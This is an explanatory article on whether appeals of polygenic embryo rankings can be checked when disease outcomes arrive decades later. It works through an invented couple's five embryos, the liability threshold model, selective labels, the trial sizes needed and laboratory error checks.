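# How much of an appealed AI decision can be checked when outcomes come decades later

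## Embryo ranking and what it means to appeal it

Polygenic embryo screening scores embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) for their inherited risk of common diseases such as diabetes, heart disease and some cancers. Parents can use the scores to choose which embryo to transfer to the womb. The scores come from statistical models fitted to the DNA and health records of very large numbers of adults. Parents receive an embryo ranking, which lists their embryos in order, each with a predicted disease risk or a predicted trait such as height. Several companies in the United States sell the service.

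Most of the diseases used to rank embryos appear in middle age or later. Parents who doubt a ranking therefore have to dispute it decades before anyone can see how the child's health turned out, and most of the embryos they pass over never become people. Other AI forecasts have this problem in milder forms. Embryo ranking is a useful case because the steps from the cells to the printed risk are fairly distinct, so one can ask what a reviewer could still check at each step.

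### From eggs to DNA data

An IVF clinic stimulates the ovaries with hormones, collects the eggs in a minor operation and fertilises them in the laboratory. Some eggs fail to fertilise and some embryos stop growing, so the number left varies widely. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing* (2026) covered 1,722 embryos from 310 cycles, an average of between five and six per cycle. Klausner, Revital and colleagues (2026) assume a mean of four embryos with normal chromosomes in one of the worked examples in *PEStimate*, a paper on an online calculator for the effects of screening.

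Parents who want one child must then choose an embryo. In the early days of IVF, doctors looked at the embryos and picked whichever seemed healthiest, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* (2025). Later, clinics began testing for missing or extra chromosomes and for single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Polygenic embryo screening uses the same kind of sample as these tests. Five to seven days after fertilisation, a technician removes a few cells from the trophectoderm, the outer layer of the embryo, which later forms the placenta. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (Capalbo, de Wert and colleagues, 2024) describes this as current practice for all genetic testing of embryos.

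A few cells hold very little DNA, so the laboratory first copies it many times. It then reads the copies either by genotyping, which checks a fixed set of positions in the genome where people are known to differ, or by sequencing, which reads the DNA letter by letter, often thinly and with gaps. Algorithms fill the gaps using the parents' DNA, since every stretch of an embryo's genome comes from one parent or the other. *ImputePGTA*, an announcement by the US provider Herasight, describes a method that rebuilds each embryo's genome from a routine chromosome test and the parents' fully sequenced genomes. Herasight's laboratory in North Carolina handles the parents' saliva or blood samples in small tubes and also receives the embryo cells (Michigan Public, 2026), and each tube has to carry the right label.

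### How a polygenic score is built

Variants in one gene almost entirely determine whether a child will have cystic fibrosis. The risk of type 2 diabetes, by contrast, is affected slightly by each of hundreds or thousands of places in the genome, and diet, illness and chance account for much of the remaining risk.

Researchers find these places through genome-wide association studies. They collect DNA from many people with the disease and many without it, and read between 500,000 and a million positions where people commonly differ by one letter. They infer the letters at millions more positions from known patterns of which neighbouring variants are inherited together. They then test each variant separately to see whether people with the disease carry it more often than people without it, and estimate its effect size, which is usually tiny. For example, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot)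 Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that a single height-increasing variant adds between 0.1 and 1 millimetre, and a person can carry two copies, one from each parent.

A polygenic score adds these effects up. It is a weighted count of the variants that a person or embryo carries:

score = (weight 1 × copies of variant 1) + (weight 2 × copies of variant 2) + …

An embryo has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant. An embryo with two copies of a variant weighted 0.003, one copy of a variant weighted 0.002 and no copies of a third gets 0.008 from those three positions, and the sum includes all the other positions in the same way.

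Machine learning is used to choose the weights. The simplest approach takes the effect sizes from the association study, drops variants that duplicate their neighbours or have weak evidence, and sets the cut-offs that predict best in a separate dataset. Newer methods also model which variants tend to be inherited together, what is known about their function, and how people of different ancestries differ. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* reports weights for about 7.3 million variants for each disease, and for type 2 diabetes the company used data from roughly 250,000 people with the disease and 1.5 million without. The weights are set before an embryo reaches the laboratory, and the provider then applies the same arithmetic to every embryo, with no case-by-case judgement.

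The variants in a polygenic score seldom cause disease themselves. Capalbo and colleagues explain that most lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins, and that they predict disease because they sit close to some unknown variant that does have an effect. A reviewer therefore cannot check one of the 7.3 million weights by looking up what the gene does. The only test is how well the whole score predicts disease in people whose health is already known.

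### From a score to a stated risk

Parents cannot use a score on its own. Providers and researchers commonly convert it into a probability using the liability threshold model, which geneticists have used since the mid-twentieth century. The model assumes that everyone has a liability to the disease, which is the sum of all its genetic and other causes and is normally distributed in the population. People whose liability exceeds a threshold develop the disease, and others do not. No one can measure liability directly, and its scale is a convention, with a population mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

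The model needs the lifetime risk in the population, which fixes the threshold, and the variance explained (r²), which is the share of the differences in liability that the score accounts for. For type 2 diabetes, Klausner and colleagues use a lifetime risk of 19.9% and an r² of 0.21. Both figures come from *Development and validation of polygenic scores for within-family prediction of disease risks* (Moore, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind Herasight's scores. For 19.9% of people to lie above the threshold, it must be 0.845. The score leaves 79% of the variance unexplained, and the standard deviation of that remainder is the square root of 0.79, or 0.889.

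A hypothetical couple has five embryos with normal chromosomes and asks a provider to rank them for type 2 diabetes. Both parents have average scores. Children's scores equal the mean of their parents' scores on average, so the embryos' scores vary around zero. They vary less than the scores of unrelated people because the variance among siblings is half that in the population. In liability units, the five scores are −0.40, −0.32, 0, +0.20 and +0.45.

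For embryo A, with a score of −0.40, the calculation runs as follows. To reach the threshold, all the other causes together would have to add 0.845 + 0.40 = 1.245. Divided by their standard deviation of 0.889, that is 1.40 standard deviations above average. A normally distributed quantity lands that high about 8% of the time, so A's predicted lifetime risk is 8%. In symbols, with Φ for the cumulative normal distribution:

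risk = 1 − Φ((threshold − score) / √(1 − r²))

| Rank | Embryo | Score | Distance to threshold | Distance in standard deviations of the remainder | Predicted lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −0.40 | 1.245 | 1.40 | 8% |
| 2 | B | −0.32 | 1.165 | 1.31 | 9.5% |
| 3 | C | 0 | 0.845 | 0.95 | 17% |
| 4 | D | +0.20 | 0.645 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 5 | E | +0.45 | 0.395 | 0.44 | 33% |

Embryo C has an exactly average score but a risk below the population's 19.9%. Risk rises faster above the average score than it falls below it, so people with high scores pull the population figure up. A person who grows from embryo E has a two in three chance of never getting diabetes, and about one in twelve people with embryo A's score will get it.

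The risks in the table depend heavily on the assumed lifetime risk, and estimates of it vary. Orchid, another US provider, scales its type 2 diabetes risks to a lifetime figure of 35.65%. Its test data came from the UK Biobank, a research database of about half a million people, and only 7.1% of the group it used had the diagnosis. Using 35.65% in the formula with the same five scores changes A's risk to 19% and E's to 54%, but the order stays the same. A couple could therefore have good reason to dispute the percentages on their report without having any reason to dispute the ranking.

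### From the ranking to an adult

When embryos are scored for one disease, the scores determine their order, but parents may use the ranking in different ways. Klausner and colleagues model two strategies. Parents either transfer the embryo with the lowest score or exclude those above a cut-off and pick at random among the rest. Capalbo and colleagues add that parents can treat the scores as information only and let the clinic choose by the embryo's appearance.

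Ranking embryos on several diseases requires deciding how much each one counts. Genomic Prediction, the oldest of the providers, combines its predictions into an "embryo health score", and Herasight offers a "polygenic longevity index". According to Astral Codex Ten, these indices weigh conditions by their effects on length of life and on patients' own ratings of its quality. Parents may fear cancer more than a heart attack, or schizophrenia more than either, and genetic data can't show whose weighting is right.

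Several parties share the decision. The provider chooses the data, the fitting method, the assumed lifetime risk and any index. The clinic takes the cells and transfers the embryo. The parents choose which embryo to transfer, and the ranking is formally only advice. But it has more influence than "advice" suggests, because the parents have little else to help them distinguish between five embryos.

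The chosen embryo may never become a child. In their examples, Klausner and colleagues assume that half of all transfers of embryos with normal chromosomes lead to a birth. If the couple work down their list until a transfer succeeds, the chance that their child comes from A is one in two, from B one in four and from C one in eight. The chance that none of the five embryos leads to a birth is one in 32. A child from a transfer in December 2026 would not reach 45, the average age at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes according to Astral Codex Ten, until 2072.

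### The service from 2019 to 2026

Embryo ranking has a short commercial history. Treff, Eccles and colleagues, all founders or employees of Genomic Prediction, reported the first clinical case in *Utility and First Clinical Application of Screening Embryos for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2019). The patients were two men who used donor eggs and whose relatives had heart disease, stroke, breast cancer and type 2 diabetes. The company tested six embryos for twelve conditions. One sample failed because the DNA did not copy properly. The other five embryos had normal chromosomes, but two showed a high risk of breast cancer. The couple chose to go through another cycle before any transfer.

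The company's reports at that time labeled an embryo "high risk" for a disease if its score fell in the top 2% of its population, and "normal risk" otherwise. On their scores alone, all five of the invented couple's embryos would be labeled normal risk, because even E, the highest scorer, is at about the 84th percentile. A ranking would put E last, with four times A's risk. E's DNA and score are the same in both reports, but only the ranking is likely to lead parents to set E aside.

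In 2021 Genomic Prediction announced the first baby from the procedure. Orchid followed in 2023 with whole-genome sequencing, which can also detect mutations that neither parent carries. In a 2024 survey of the field, Capalbo and colleagues counted three US companies (Genomic Prediction, Orchid and MyOme) and put the number of couples who had used Genomic Prediction's test in the low hundreds. They also noted that the United States does not regulate genetic testing of embryos.

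Until 2025, the companies screened embryos only for diseases. Nucleus Genomics then began to predict height, body mass index, eye colour and IQ from Genomic Prediction's raw data. Weeks later, Herasight launched with its own IQ predictor and publicly attacked its rivals' figures. In 2025, Genomic Prediction charged $3,250 for five embryos. Porneso's overview of September 2026 lists Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Nucleus and Herasight as the companies in the field. In December 2026, CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* that Nucleus says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases as well as predict traits.

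The American Society for Reproductive Medicine stated in December 2025 that the evidence does not support the accuracy, safety or clinical value of embryo ranking, and that the practice risks misleading patients. In its favor, Moore and colleagues report that 16 of their 17 disease scores predict as well within families as among unrelated people. This open disagreement among specialists makes it more likely that some couples who buy a ranking will want it re-examined.

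### What an appeal would contest

Ground truth is the later fact that a prediction could be judged against. For embryo A, it is whether the person who grows from it develops type 2 diabetes. In an appeal, an affected party asks someone with the power to change the result or grant a remedy to re-examine that result. A couple who ask the provider's genetic counsellor to explain the table, or who pay another company for a second ranking, have not appealed, though either step might give them material for an appeal. Before the transfer, a corrected ranking can still change which embryo they choose. After the birth, it can only lead to remedies such as a refund, damages or a correction for future customers, and which of these they can get depends on the law.

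There appears to be no public description of a formal review at any of the four companies, though their terms of service may provide for one. Treff and colleagues provide the closest thing to a description, the text that Genomic Prediction's counsellors used before patients gave consent. It recommends a repeat biopsy if a sample yields no DNA or no interpretable result, but offers no procedure for patients who doubt a clear result.

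An objection to a ranking can rest on six different grounds.

| Ground | What the couple would allege | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sample | The data do not represent the embryo whose name they bear | The laboratory swapped the tubes for A and E |
| Wrong computation | The provider misread the DNA or misapplied its own model | The software loaded an outdated file of variant weights |
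| Invalid model | The score predicts disease less well than the provider states | Among siblings, the score explains far less than 21% of liability |
| Overstated benefit | Choosing by the score lowers the risk by less than the provider promised | The promised reduction assumed that every transfer leads to a birth |
| Wrong weights | The ranking puts some diseases or traits above others in a way the couple reject | A combined index gave little importance to schizophrenia, which runs in the family |
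| Bad result | The disease that the couple tried to avoid occurred | The child from embryo A develops diabetes at 45 |

In this table, "weights" means how much importance an index gives to each disease. The weights of single variants within a score count as part of the computation and the model.

An appeal can succeed on one ground and fail on the others. A laboratory can read the right cells without error and feed the data into a poor model. An excellent model can be sold with an advertisement that exaggerates what it can do for a couple with five embryos. A bad result proves little by itself, because about eight in every hundred people with A's score will develop diabetes even if the provider did everything correctly. The grounds also differ in when they can be checked. A reviewer could examine leftover DNA, data files and software next week, provided that the laboratory has kept them.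 The model's accuracy can be tested on adults who have already lived long enough to fall ill. Only an appeal over a bad result has to wait to see whether the child develops the disease.

The invented couple ask, "Why A and not B?" because B looks a little better under the microscope. They also ask, "Why not E?" because they are uneasy about setting aside an embryo that would most likely grow into a person without diabetes.

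A and B differ by 0.08 liability units, or about one and a half percentage points of risk. A modest change in the variant weights, or a few misread positions, could put B first. A and E differ by 0.85 units, or 25 percentage points, so errors that small would still leave E last. The couple would need to find a much larger fault to overturn E's ranking, such as a swapped tube or a score that hardly predicts differences between siblings.

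## Five reasons an outcome may not settle an appeal

Suppose the couple have a child from embryo A, and the child develops type 2 diabetes in 2072, at age 45. A reviewer could not safely conclude from this that the ranking was wrong. If the child had stayed healthy, the reviewer could not safely conclude that it was right either.

An outcome can fail to settle an appeal for five reasons. They are worth separating because a remedy for one often doesn't fix another.

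| Condition | In embryo ranking | In another field |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome is late | Type 2 diabetes appears at about 45 on average | Customers report card fraud days or weeks after the payment |
| Nobody ever observes the outcome | Embryos that stay in the freezer never become adults | Nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court |
| The outcome is partly chance | About 8 in 100 people with A's score get diabetes anyway | Some released defendants with a low predicted risk miss court |
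| Someone's action changes the outcome | Parents worry less about diet because the predicted risk is low | Bail money gives a defendant a reason to appear |
| People do not agree on the right answer | "Best embryo" depends on how much each disease matters | Only another court can rule that a judgment was wrong |

### The outcome is late

In card fraud, outcomes arrive only a little late. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) explains that a bank usually learns whether a payment was genuine only when customers complain about charges they did not make, which takes days or weeks. In medicine the wait can be months or years. The paper calls the time between a decision and the news of its outcome a "blind period".

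A bank's blind period is short compared with the working life of its fraud model. An analyst who finds in March that the model missed many of January's frauds can retrain it, and the bank can refund the customers. Embryo A's blind period lasts about 45 years. By the end of it, the provider, if it still exists, will have replaced the score many times, and the couple will no longer be able to choose a different embryo.

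The two delays also have different causes. The bank is only waiting to find out whether the person who used the card was its owner or a thief, which was already settled when the payment went through. But when the couple read their report, most of what will decide whether A's child gets diabetes has yet to happen.

### Nobody ever observes the outcome

When a judge in the United States releases a defendant before trial, a prediction about that defendant can be checked, because records will later show whether the defendant came to court and whether the police arrested them again. If the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this pattern in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and past human decisions determine which labels exist. *Bridging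 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) adds that the problem extends well beyond criminal justice, especially to decisions that screen people in or out.

Collecting more records of released defendants will not show how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the released defendants are not a random sample. A judge may notice something that is missing from the file, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, and release that defendant while jailing another whose file looks the same. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants with the same predicted risk, and 15 of the 60 miss court. If released, the other 40 might all have appeared or all have missed court, so the true rate of missing court for the whole group could be anywhere from 15% to 55%.

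*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions under which an evaluator can get a single figure instead of a range. Among people whose recorded details match, release must be unrelated to how they would have behaved (conditional missingness at random). Every kind of person must also have a real chance of release ("strict overlap"). If judges act on unrecorded information, the first assumption fails and the evaluator can get only a range.

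Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way round this, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. An evaluator starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, because that judge leaves the fewest outcomes missing. The model then selects the riskiest of them for jail until the share of defendants still released matches a stricter judge's. The evaluator can now compare how often the defendants released by the model and by the stricter judge missed court, without guessing about anyone in jail. The comparison is fair only if both judges received similar cases. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer methods of this kind by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tried them on real criminal justice data.

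Embryo ranking has the same gap, but hidden knowledge is less of a worry than it is with judges, because parents know little about an embryo beyond its scores, its chromosomes and its appearance, and a clinic can record all of these. The bigger problem is that few low-ranked embryos become children. A couple who work down their list have their child from A half the time, but from E only once in 32. If all couples did this, researchers would eventually have many adults who had once been top-ranked embryos and very few who had been ranked last. They would have to test the prediction that E has four times A's risk on those few. Where contraction relies on lenient judges, here it would need couples who raise a child from nearly every embryo they have, and there can't be many of them.

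Frozen embryos provide a little of the missing comparison. Capalbo and colleagues expect patients who need IVF anyway to keep their remaining embryos in case a transfer fails, or for later children. If the couple come back for B in 2029, there will eventually be two lives to compare, but they would still be weak evidence. If every figure in the ranking is right, and we treat the two lives as independent for simplicity, there is an 83% chance that neither child ever gets diabetes. There is a 16% chance that exactly one of them does, and in 46% of those cases it is A's child, the one with the better score. If the couple used E instead of B, it would be A's child in only 15% of such cases, so a reviewer could learn more from that pair. But couples who trust the ranking are least likely to use E.

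### The outcome is partly chance

Most people stay healthy even when their risk is strongly raised. Capalbo and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of the population and a score that identifies a group at three times that risk. Seventy per cent of that group will never get the disease. Similarly, A's child may simply have been unlucky.

One life is still some evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much. Consider two hypotheses about the score. If it is valid, A's risk was 8.1%, which the ranking rounded to 8%. If it is worthless, it carries no information about A, whose risk was then the population's 19.9%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what happened if the score is valid, divided by its probability if the score is worthless:

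- A's child develops diabetes: 8.1 / 19.9 = 0.41
- A's child stays healthy: 91.9 / 80.1 = 1.15

The reviewer multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. If the reviewer thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, a diagnosis of diabetes changes the odds from 1 to 1 to 0.41 to 1, which is a 29% probability that the score is valid. If the child stays healthy for life, the probability rises only from 50% to 53%. A reviewer who was already 90% confident in the score, perhaps because of studies in adults, would still be nearly 80% confident after the diagnosis.

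Even these figures probably overstate how much one person's outcome can show, because few disputes are about whether a score is perfect or worthless. If the score predicts half as well as the provider states, A's true risk is between 8.1% and 19.9%, and the ratio is closer to 1.

Reducing the role of chance takes more cases, not a longer wait. If the score is valid, outcomes for about 56 people from embryos with A's score would typically favor a valid score over a worthless one by 20 to 1. Four or five of them would have diabetes if the score is valid, and about eleven if it is worthless. Courts can collect outcomes for that many people fairly quickly. If a risk tool gives thousands of released defendants a 20% chance of missing court, an evaluator can count how many missed it once the hearing dates have passed. An embryo screening company would have to wait for its customers' children to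 reach middle age.

### Someone's action changes the outcome

People may act on a prediction and change the outcome. In a review, Capalbo and colleagues warn that parents who have selected a low-risk embryo may see the child as "immune", keep a less healthy home or put off seeing a doctor. Children who know of their low risk may develop unhealthy habits. The review suggests these behaviours could cancel the gains from screening. A high risk score could have the opposite effect, or lead to so much monitoring that doctors diagnose and treat mild problems they would otherwise have missed. Nobody has measured these effects in families that used embryo ranking. They may be small, since the review also cites research in which telling people their genetic risk did little to change their behaviour.

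New treatments could matter more. For example, a drug introduced in 2050 might halve everyone's risk of diabetes. A's risk would then be about 4% if the score is valid and 10% if it is worthless. If A stayed healthy, a reviewer who started at even odds that the score is valid would move only to 52%, because A would probably stay healthy either way.

Bail money is meant to prevent the failure to appear that a risk tool predicts, since defendants who post it lose it if they don't appear. When a defendant with a high predicted risk does appear, the prediction may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the defendant appeared to avoid losing the money. In card fraud, Solozobov describes how thieves adapt to a detection model while keeping their payments statistically similar to genuine ones. In both fields, an evaluator needs a comparison group that faced the same risk without the intervention,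 and a single family has no such group.

### People do not agree on the right answer

Even without these obstacles, if all five embryos had grown up and the couple had complete medical records for each of them, they could still disagree about which embryo had been the best choice. For example, the person from A might have got diabetes at 45, the person from B might have had a severe depression at 20 and recovered, and the person from C might have had a heart attack at 70.

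The University of Melbourne's *Want a tall, smart child?* calls choices between heart disease, schizophrenia, IQ and height "impossible value judgements". Some philosophers hold that parents should select the child who can expect the best life. Capalbo and colleagues report that the main objection to using disease scores for this is that a lower risk of disease does not necessarily mean a better life. *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2025), an ethics opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, rejects any use of the test for nonmedical traits. Excluding those traits leaves fewer things to compare, but the couple still have to weigh the diseases against one another.

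Court judgments are the clearest parallel. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of human oversight under the European Union's AI law, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that no ground truth exists for a judgment apart from legal procedure, and that the only way to assess the outcome of one legal procedure is to hold another. This seems too strong for plain questions of fact, since DNA evidence can show that a convicted person was not the attacker. But only a court can overturn the conviction, and no laboratory test could show that a sentence should have been four years instead of six.

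Laux and Ruschemeier also discuss a case where a standard exists but people may reject it. The provider of a hiring system decides that a selection is fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's test. The employer may still consider it fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law may use a third standard.

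A combined index of embryo health gives each disease a weight, and no later event can show that the weights were right. A reviewer can still check whether the provider applied its index correctly and whether the couple knew how much each disease counted. A ranking for type 2 diabetes alone avoids most of this difficulty, because doctors broadly agree on who has the disease.

### The trial that would settle it

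For a single disease, a large randomised trial would overcome most of these obstacles, leaving only the wait for outcomes. Researchers would randomly assign couples either to transfer the embryo that the scores favour or to choose without scores, and would then follow the children. The children in the control group would stand in for the embryos that nobody transferred. Large numbers would average out chance, and new medicines would reach both groups alike. If a good score made some parents careless, that would rightly count as part of the effect of screening.

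The size of such a trial depends on how large a difference it has to detect. Klausner and colleagues give predicted risks with and without screening for several imaginary couples. The approximate number of births needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ is the risk without screening and p₂ is the risk with it. The 1.96 gives a two-sided significance level of 5%, so a worthless procedure would produce a "significant" difference in one trial out of twenty. The 0.84 gives 80% power, so a real effect of the predicted size would reach significance in four trials out of five.

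In the schizophrenia example, one parent has the disease, which raises the child's risk to 7.95%, about nine times the population's. Screening is predicted to lower it to 6.43%. The term in square brackets is 0.0732 + 0.0602, or about 0.133, and the squared difference between the two risks is 0.0152², or 0.000231. Dividing the first by the second gives 577. Multiplying that by 7.85, the square of the sum of the two constants before rounding, gives about 4,530 births per arm.

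| Couple and strategy | Risk without screening | Risk with screening | Births needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes: one child already affected, both parents with high scores, lowest of five embryos | 4.45% | 2.24% | about 1,035 |
| Schizophrenia: one parent affected, four embryos on average, lowest score chosen | 7.95% | 6.43% | about 4,530 |
| Heart disease: no known family history, embryos in the top 10% of risk excluded | 8.3% | 7.91% | about 77,000 |

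The heart disease trial is so large because the couple only avoid the highest scores and because the score explains just 5% of the variance in liability. The predicted difference is about a quarter of the difference in the schizophrenia example. The formula squares the difference, so the trial has to be about 17 times as big.

These are minimum sizes. If a fifth of the participants dropped out, the schizophrenia trial would need about 5,660 births per arm. Even without dropouts, the two arms together would need about 18,000 embryo transfers, assuming half of transfers lead to a birth. Every couple would also have to include a parent with schizophrenia. Genomic Prediction had served only a few hundred couples by 2024. Schizophrenia usually begins by early adulthood, so the trial might produce results after 40 years. A heart disease trial would take closer to 70.

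Finding two thousand families for the type 1 diabetes trial would be very hard, though the trial looks almost feasible by comparison, especially since the disease often appears in childhood. The families would have to be like the couple in that example, who already have an affected child, whose own scores are in the top 5% and top 15% of the population, and who have five embryos with normal chromosomes.

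Even a successful trial would be evidence only about the promised benefit, not about whether the laboratory had labelled A's tube correctly.

### Whether a trial is a fair demand

Critics and defenders mostly accept that nobody will complete such a trial soon, but they draw different conclusions. BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site, reports that critics at the European Society of Human Genetics consider outcome studies in embryos "wellnigh impossible", because researchers might wait decades for a disease to appear. The critics consider using scores to select embryos premature at best. Capalbo and colleagues also call controlled trials of effectiveness impossible, and expect some doctors to hesitate to offer a test that no such trial has validated.

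Professional bodies in the United States base the objection on clinical utility, which means that using a test leaves people better off. A test can predict disease accurately and still lack utility. ACMG's *Polygenic Risk Score Testing Embryo Selection*, a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, found only a few published studies supporting the test as valid and none on its clinical utility. ASRM (2025) likewise advised against offering the service for now. It is hard to see what short of a lifelong trial could fully prove that embryo ranking reduces disease in later life, though neither body is necessarily demanding one.

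Defenders reply that the necessary evidence already exists. Herasight considers the technology ready because its scores predict differences between siblings. Astral Codex Ten calls polygenic embryo screening a natural extension of two well-validated technologies, genetic tests on embryos and polygenic prediction in adults. The argument from siblings has some force, because chance decides which half of each parent's DNA a child inherits, and researchers can already see which adult siblings fell ill.

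There is also a precedent for going ahead without a trial. Capalbo and colleagues point out that clinics in many countries screen embryos for harmful BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, although no trial has shown that this screening works. They see an important difference in that scientists know how BRCA variants cause disease. The size of the effect also matters. By the formula above, about a dozen people per group would be enough to confirm that a variant raises a risk from 12% to 60%. Ordinary medical records can show such a large effect convincingly, but an effect of 0.39 percentage points, as in the heart disease example, would be easy to miss or to see where none exists.

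The defenders have a good case against requiring the full trial. Doing so would in practice forbid the service until about 2070 or later, and the result would then concern a score that had been obsolete for decades. But comparing siblings in a database can show only that a score predicts disease, not what happens to families who use it, because those siblings did not go through IVF and a biopsy, and nobody raised them in the belief that they had been selected for good health.

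Researchers could study some of this now. Capalbo and colleagues call for urgent research on whether choosing embryos by score rather than appearance lowers the chance of pregnancy and birth. A randomised trial could measure births and produce results within a few years. Capalbo and colleagues also want studies of parents' regret and of the effects on children, and they recommend offering embryo ranking only in research until the balance of benefits and harms is clearer.

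How much proof it is reasonable to demand also depends on the couple. Patients who need IVF to have a child must choose an embryo somehow, and an imperfect score may be better than none. The couple in the schizophrenia example could probably conceive without help. They would take on the risks of IVF, which include high blood pressure in pregnancy and premature birth, according to the University of Melbourne article. They would do so for a predicted reduction of one and a half percentage points, which no one has yet observed in children born after screening.

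## Rechecking the sample, the DNA reading and the computation

A reviewer with access to the laboratory's samples, data and software could check for a wrong sample or an error in the computation before the couple choose an embryo.

### Whose cells were tested

If a technician swaps the tubes for A and E, the couple will transfer an embryo with a 33% risk of diabetes believing its risk is 8%, and nothing in the later calculation will look wrong.

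A reviewer can detect some mix-ups from the DNA. Another couple's cells would not match the parents. *Embryo Screening for Polygenic Disease Risk* (2021) lists checks for relatedness and contamination, along with genetic fingerprinting, among the uses of Genomic Prediction's data. But embryos A and E have the same parents, so a swap between them would pass a relatedness check. To catch it, the reviewer needs a second sample known to come from embryo A. Data from a separate chromosome test might be enough. Otherwise someone has to take more cells from the embryo, which lowers its chance of implanting, according to *Concordance of whole-genome amplified embryonic DNA with the subsequently born child* (Li, Giardina and colleagues, 2024).

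Unexplained mismatches do occur. *The first clinical validation of whole-genome screening on standard trophectoderm biopsies* (Xia, Katz and colleagues, 2024) left two embryos out of its chromosome statistics because their results disagreed with an earlier clinical test. For one, the earlier laboratory had reported three extra chromosomes, but the new test found a normal set in both the biopsy and the rest of the embryo. A mislabeled tube or a mistake in the older test could produce that pattern.

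### How much of the DNA the laboratory read

Providers differ greatly in how much of an embryo's DNA they read. Orchid sequences the copied DNA to a depth of about 30×, so it reads each position about 30 times on average. Herasight's ImputePGTA method can start from a routine chromosome test with a depth of 0.002 to 0.004×. At that depth the laboratory reads at most about one position in 250, and software must infer the rest.

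The inference works because parents pass on DNA in long blocks. Each parent has two copies of every chromosome and passes on a mix of the two, switching between copies only a few dozen times across the whole genome. The software uses the scattered reads to estimate which parental copy the embryo received at each point along each chromosome, then fills in the rest of the block from the parent's own sequence.

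For this to work, the software must determine which of a parent's variants sit together on the same copy of a chromosome. This step is called phasing. If the phasing is wrong partway along a chromosome, the software can assign the embryo the wrong letters for a whole stretch. In one comparison by Herasight, the correlation between inferred and true genotypes was 0.92 with ordinary short-read sequencing of the parents. Adding long reads, which show directly which variants lie together, raised it to 0.96, and adding grandparents' DNA as well raised it to 0.99.

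The couple should therefore ask how the laboratory sequenced their own DNA, as well as how it tested the embryos. They could also ask for the margin of error, since ImputePGTA calculates a range of plausible values for every score.

### How accurate the readings are

To test Orchid's method, embryologists took two biopsies of about five cells from each donated embryo. Xia and colleagues then compared the biopsies with the rest of the embryo. The full validation used 58 embryos and 41 laboratory cell lines, and the comparison of single-letter variants covered 25 biopsies. On average, the test found 98.1% of the variants in the embryo, and 98.0% of the variants it reported were there.

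The paper's abstract also gives an accuracy of 99.99%, which is much less informative because it counts every position in the genome, and nearly all positions match the standard human reference sequence in everyone. A test that found no variants at all would score about 99.9%. With about 3.3 million variants per biopsy, the 98% figures imply roughly 63,000 missed variants and 66,000 false ones. Most of these have little or no weight in a polygenic score, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The study did not compare polygenic scores, so it can't show how much error remains in them.

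Li and colleagues, also from Orchid, did compare scores, but for only one child. They sequenced the child's umbilical cord blood and compared it with the embryo biopsy taken before transfer. Across nine diseases, the two sets of scores differed by 2.4 percentile points on average and by 6.4 at most. The biopsy was unusually degraded, so scores from a typical sample might match more closely.

In 2022, researchers published a comparison of embryos' reconstructed genomes with the genomes of the ten children born from them. They had reconstructed each embryo's genome by combining its genotyping-array data with its parents' DNA sequences. At the positions used in the scores, 99.0% to 99.4% of genotypes matched the child's for embryos biopsied on day 5. In cycles that included embryos biopsied on day 3, when a laboratory can take only a single cell, 97.2% to 99.1% matched. The embryos' scores accounted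 for 94.7% of the variation in the children's scores.

Herasight's test covered six children from four families. For the two embryos with ultra-sparse data, the scores were off by 0.16 standard deviations on average. For embryos with array data, which are much denser, Herasight reports an average error of 0.023.

Together these comparisons cover 17 children, enough to show that embryo scores are usually close to the child's own, but far too few to show how often a laboratory makes a gross error such as a swap. If swaps affected one embryo in 200, a study of 17 children would most likely find none. The National Society of Genetic Counselors (2025) publicised another test, in which whole-genome sequencing was over 99% accurate, but that test concerned variants that cause disease on their own.

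### The error needed to change the order

Whether errors of this size matter depends on how far apart the embryos' scores are. A score that explains 21% of the variance in liability has a standard deviation of √0.21, or 0.458 liability units, in the population. The gap of 0.08 units between A and B is therefore 0.17 standard deviations, and the gap of 0.85 units between A and E is 1.85.

An average error of 0.16 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.20 if the errors are normally distributed, or 0.092 liability units. Both embryos have an error, so the error in the difference between them is larger by a factor of √2, which makes it 0.13. If the true scores are the ones in the couple's table, the chance that the laboratory would nevertheless put B ahead of A is:

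Φ(−0.08 / 0.13) = 27%

| Source of the error estimate | Standard deviation of the error, in population units | Chance that B comes out ahead of A | Chance that E comes out ahead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herasight, ultra-sparse data (two embryos) | 0.20 | 27% | less than one in a billion |
| Comparison with ten children, array data | 0.23 | 30% | less than one in 100 million |
| Herasight, array data (four embryos) | 0.03 | about one in 100,000 | practically nil |

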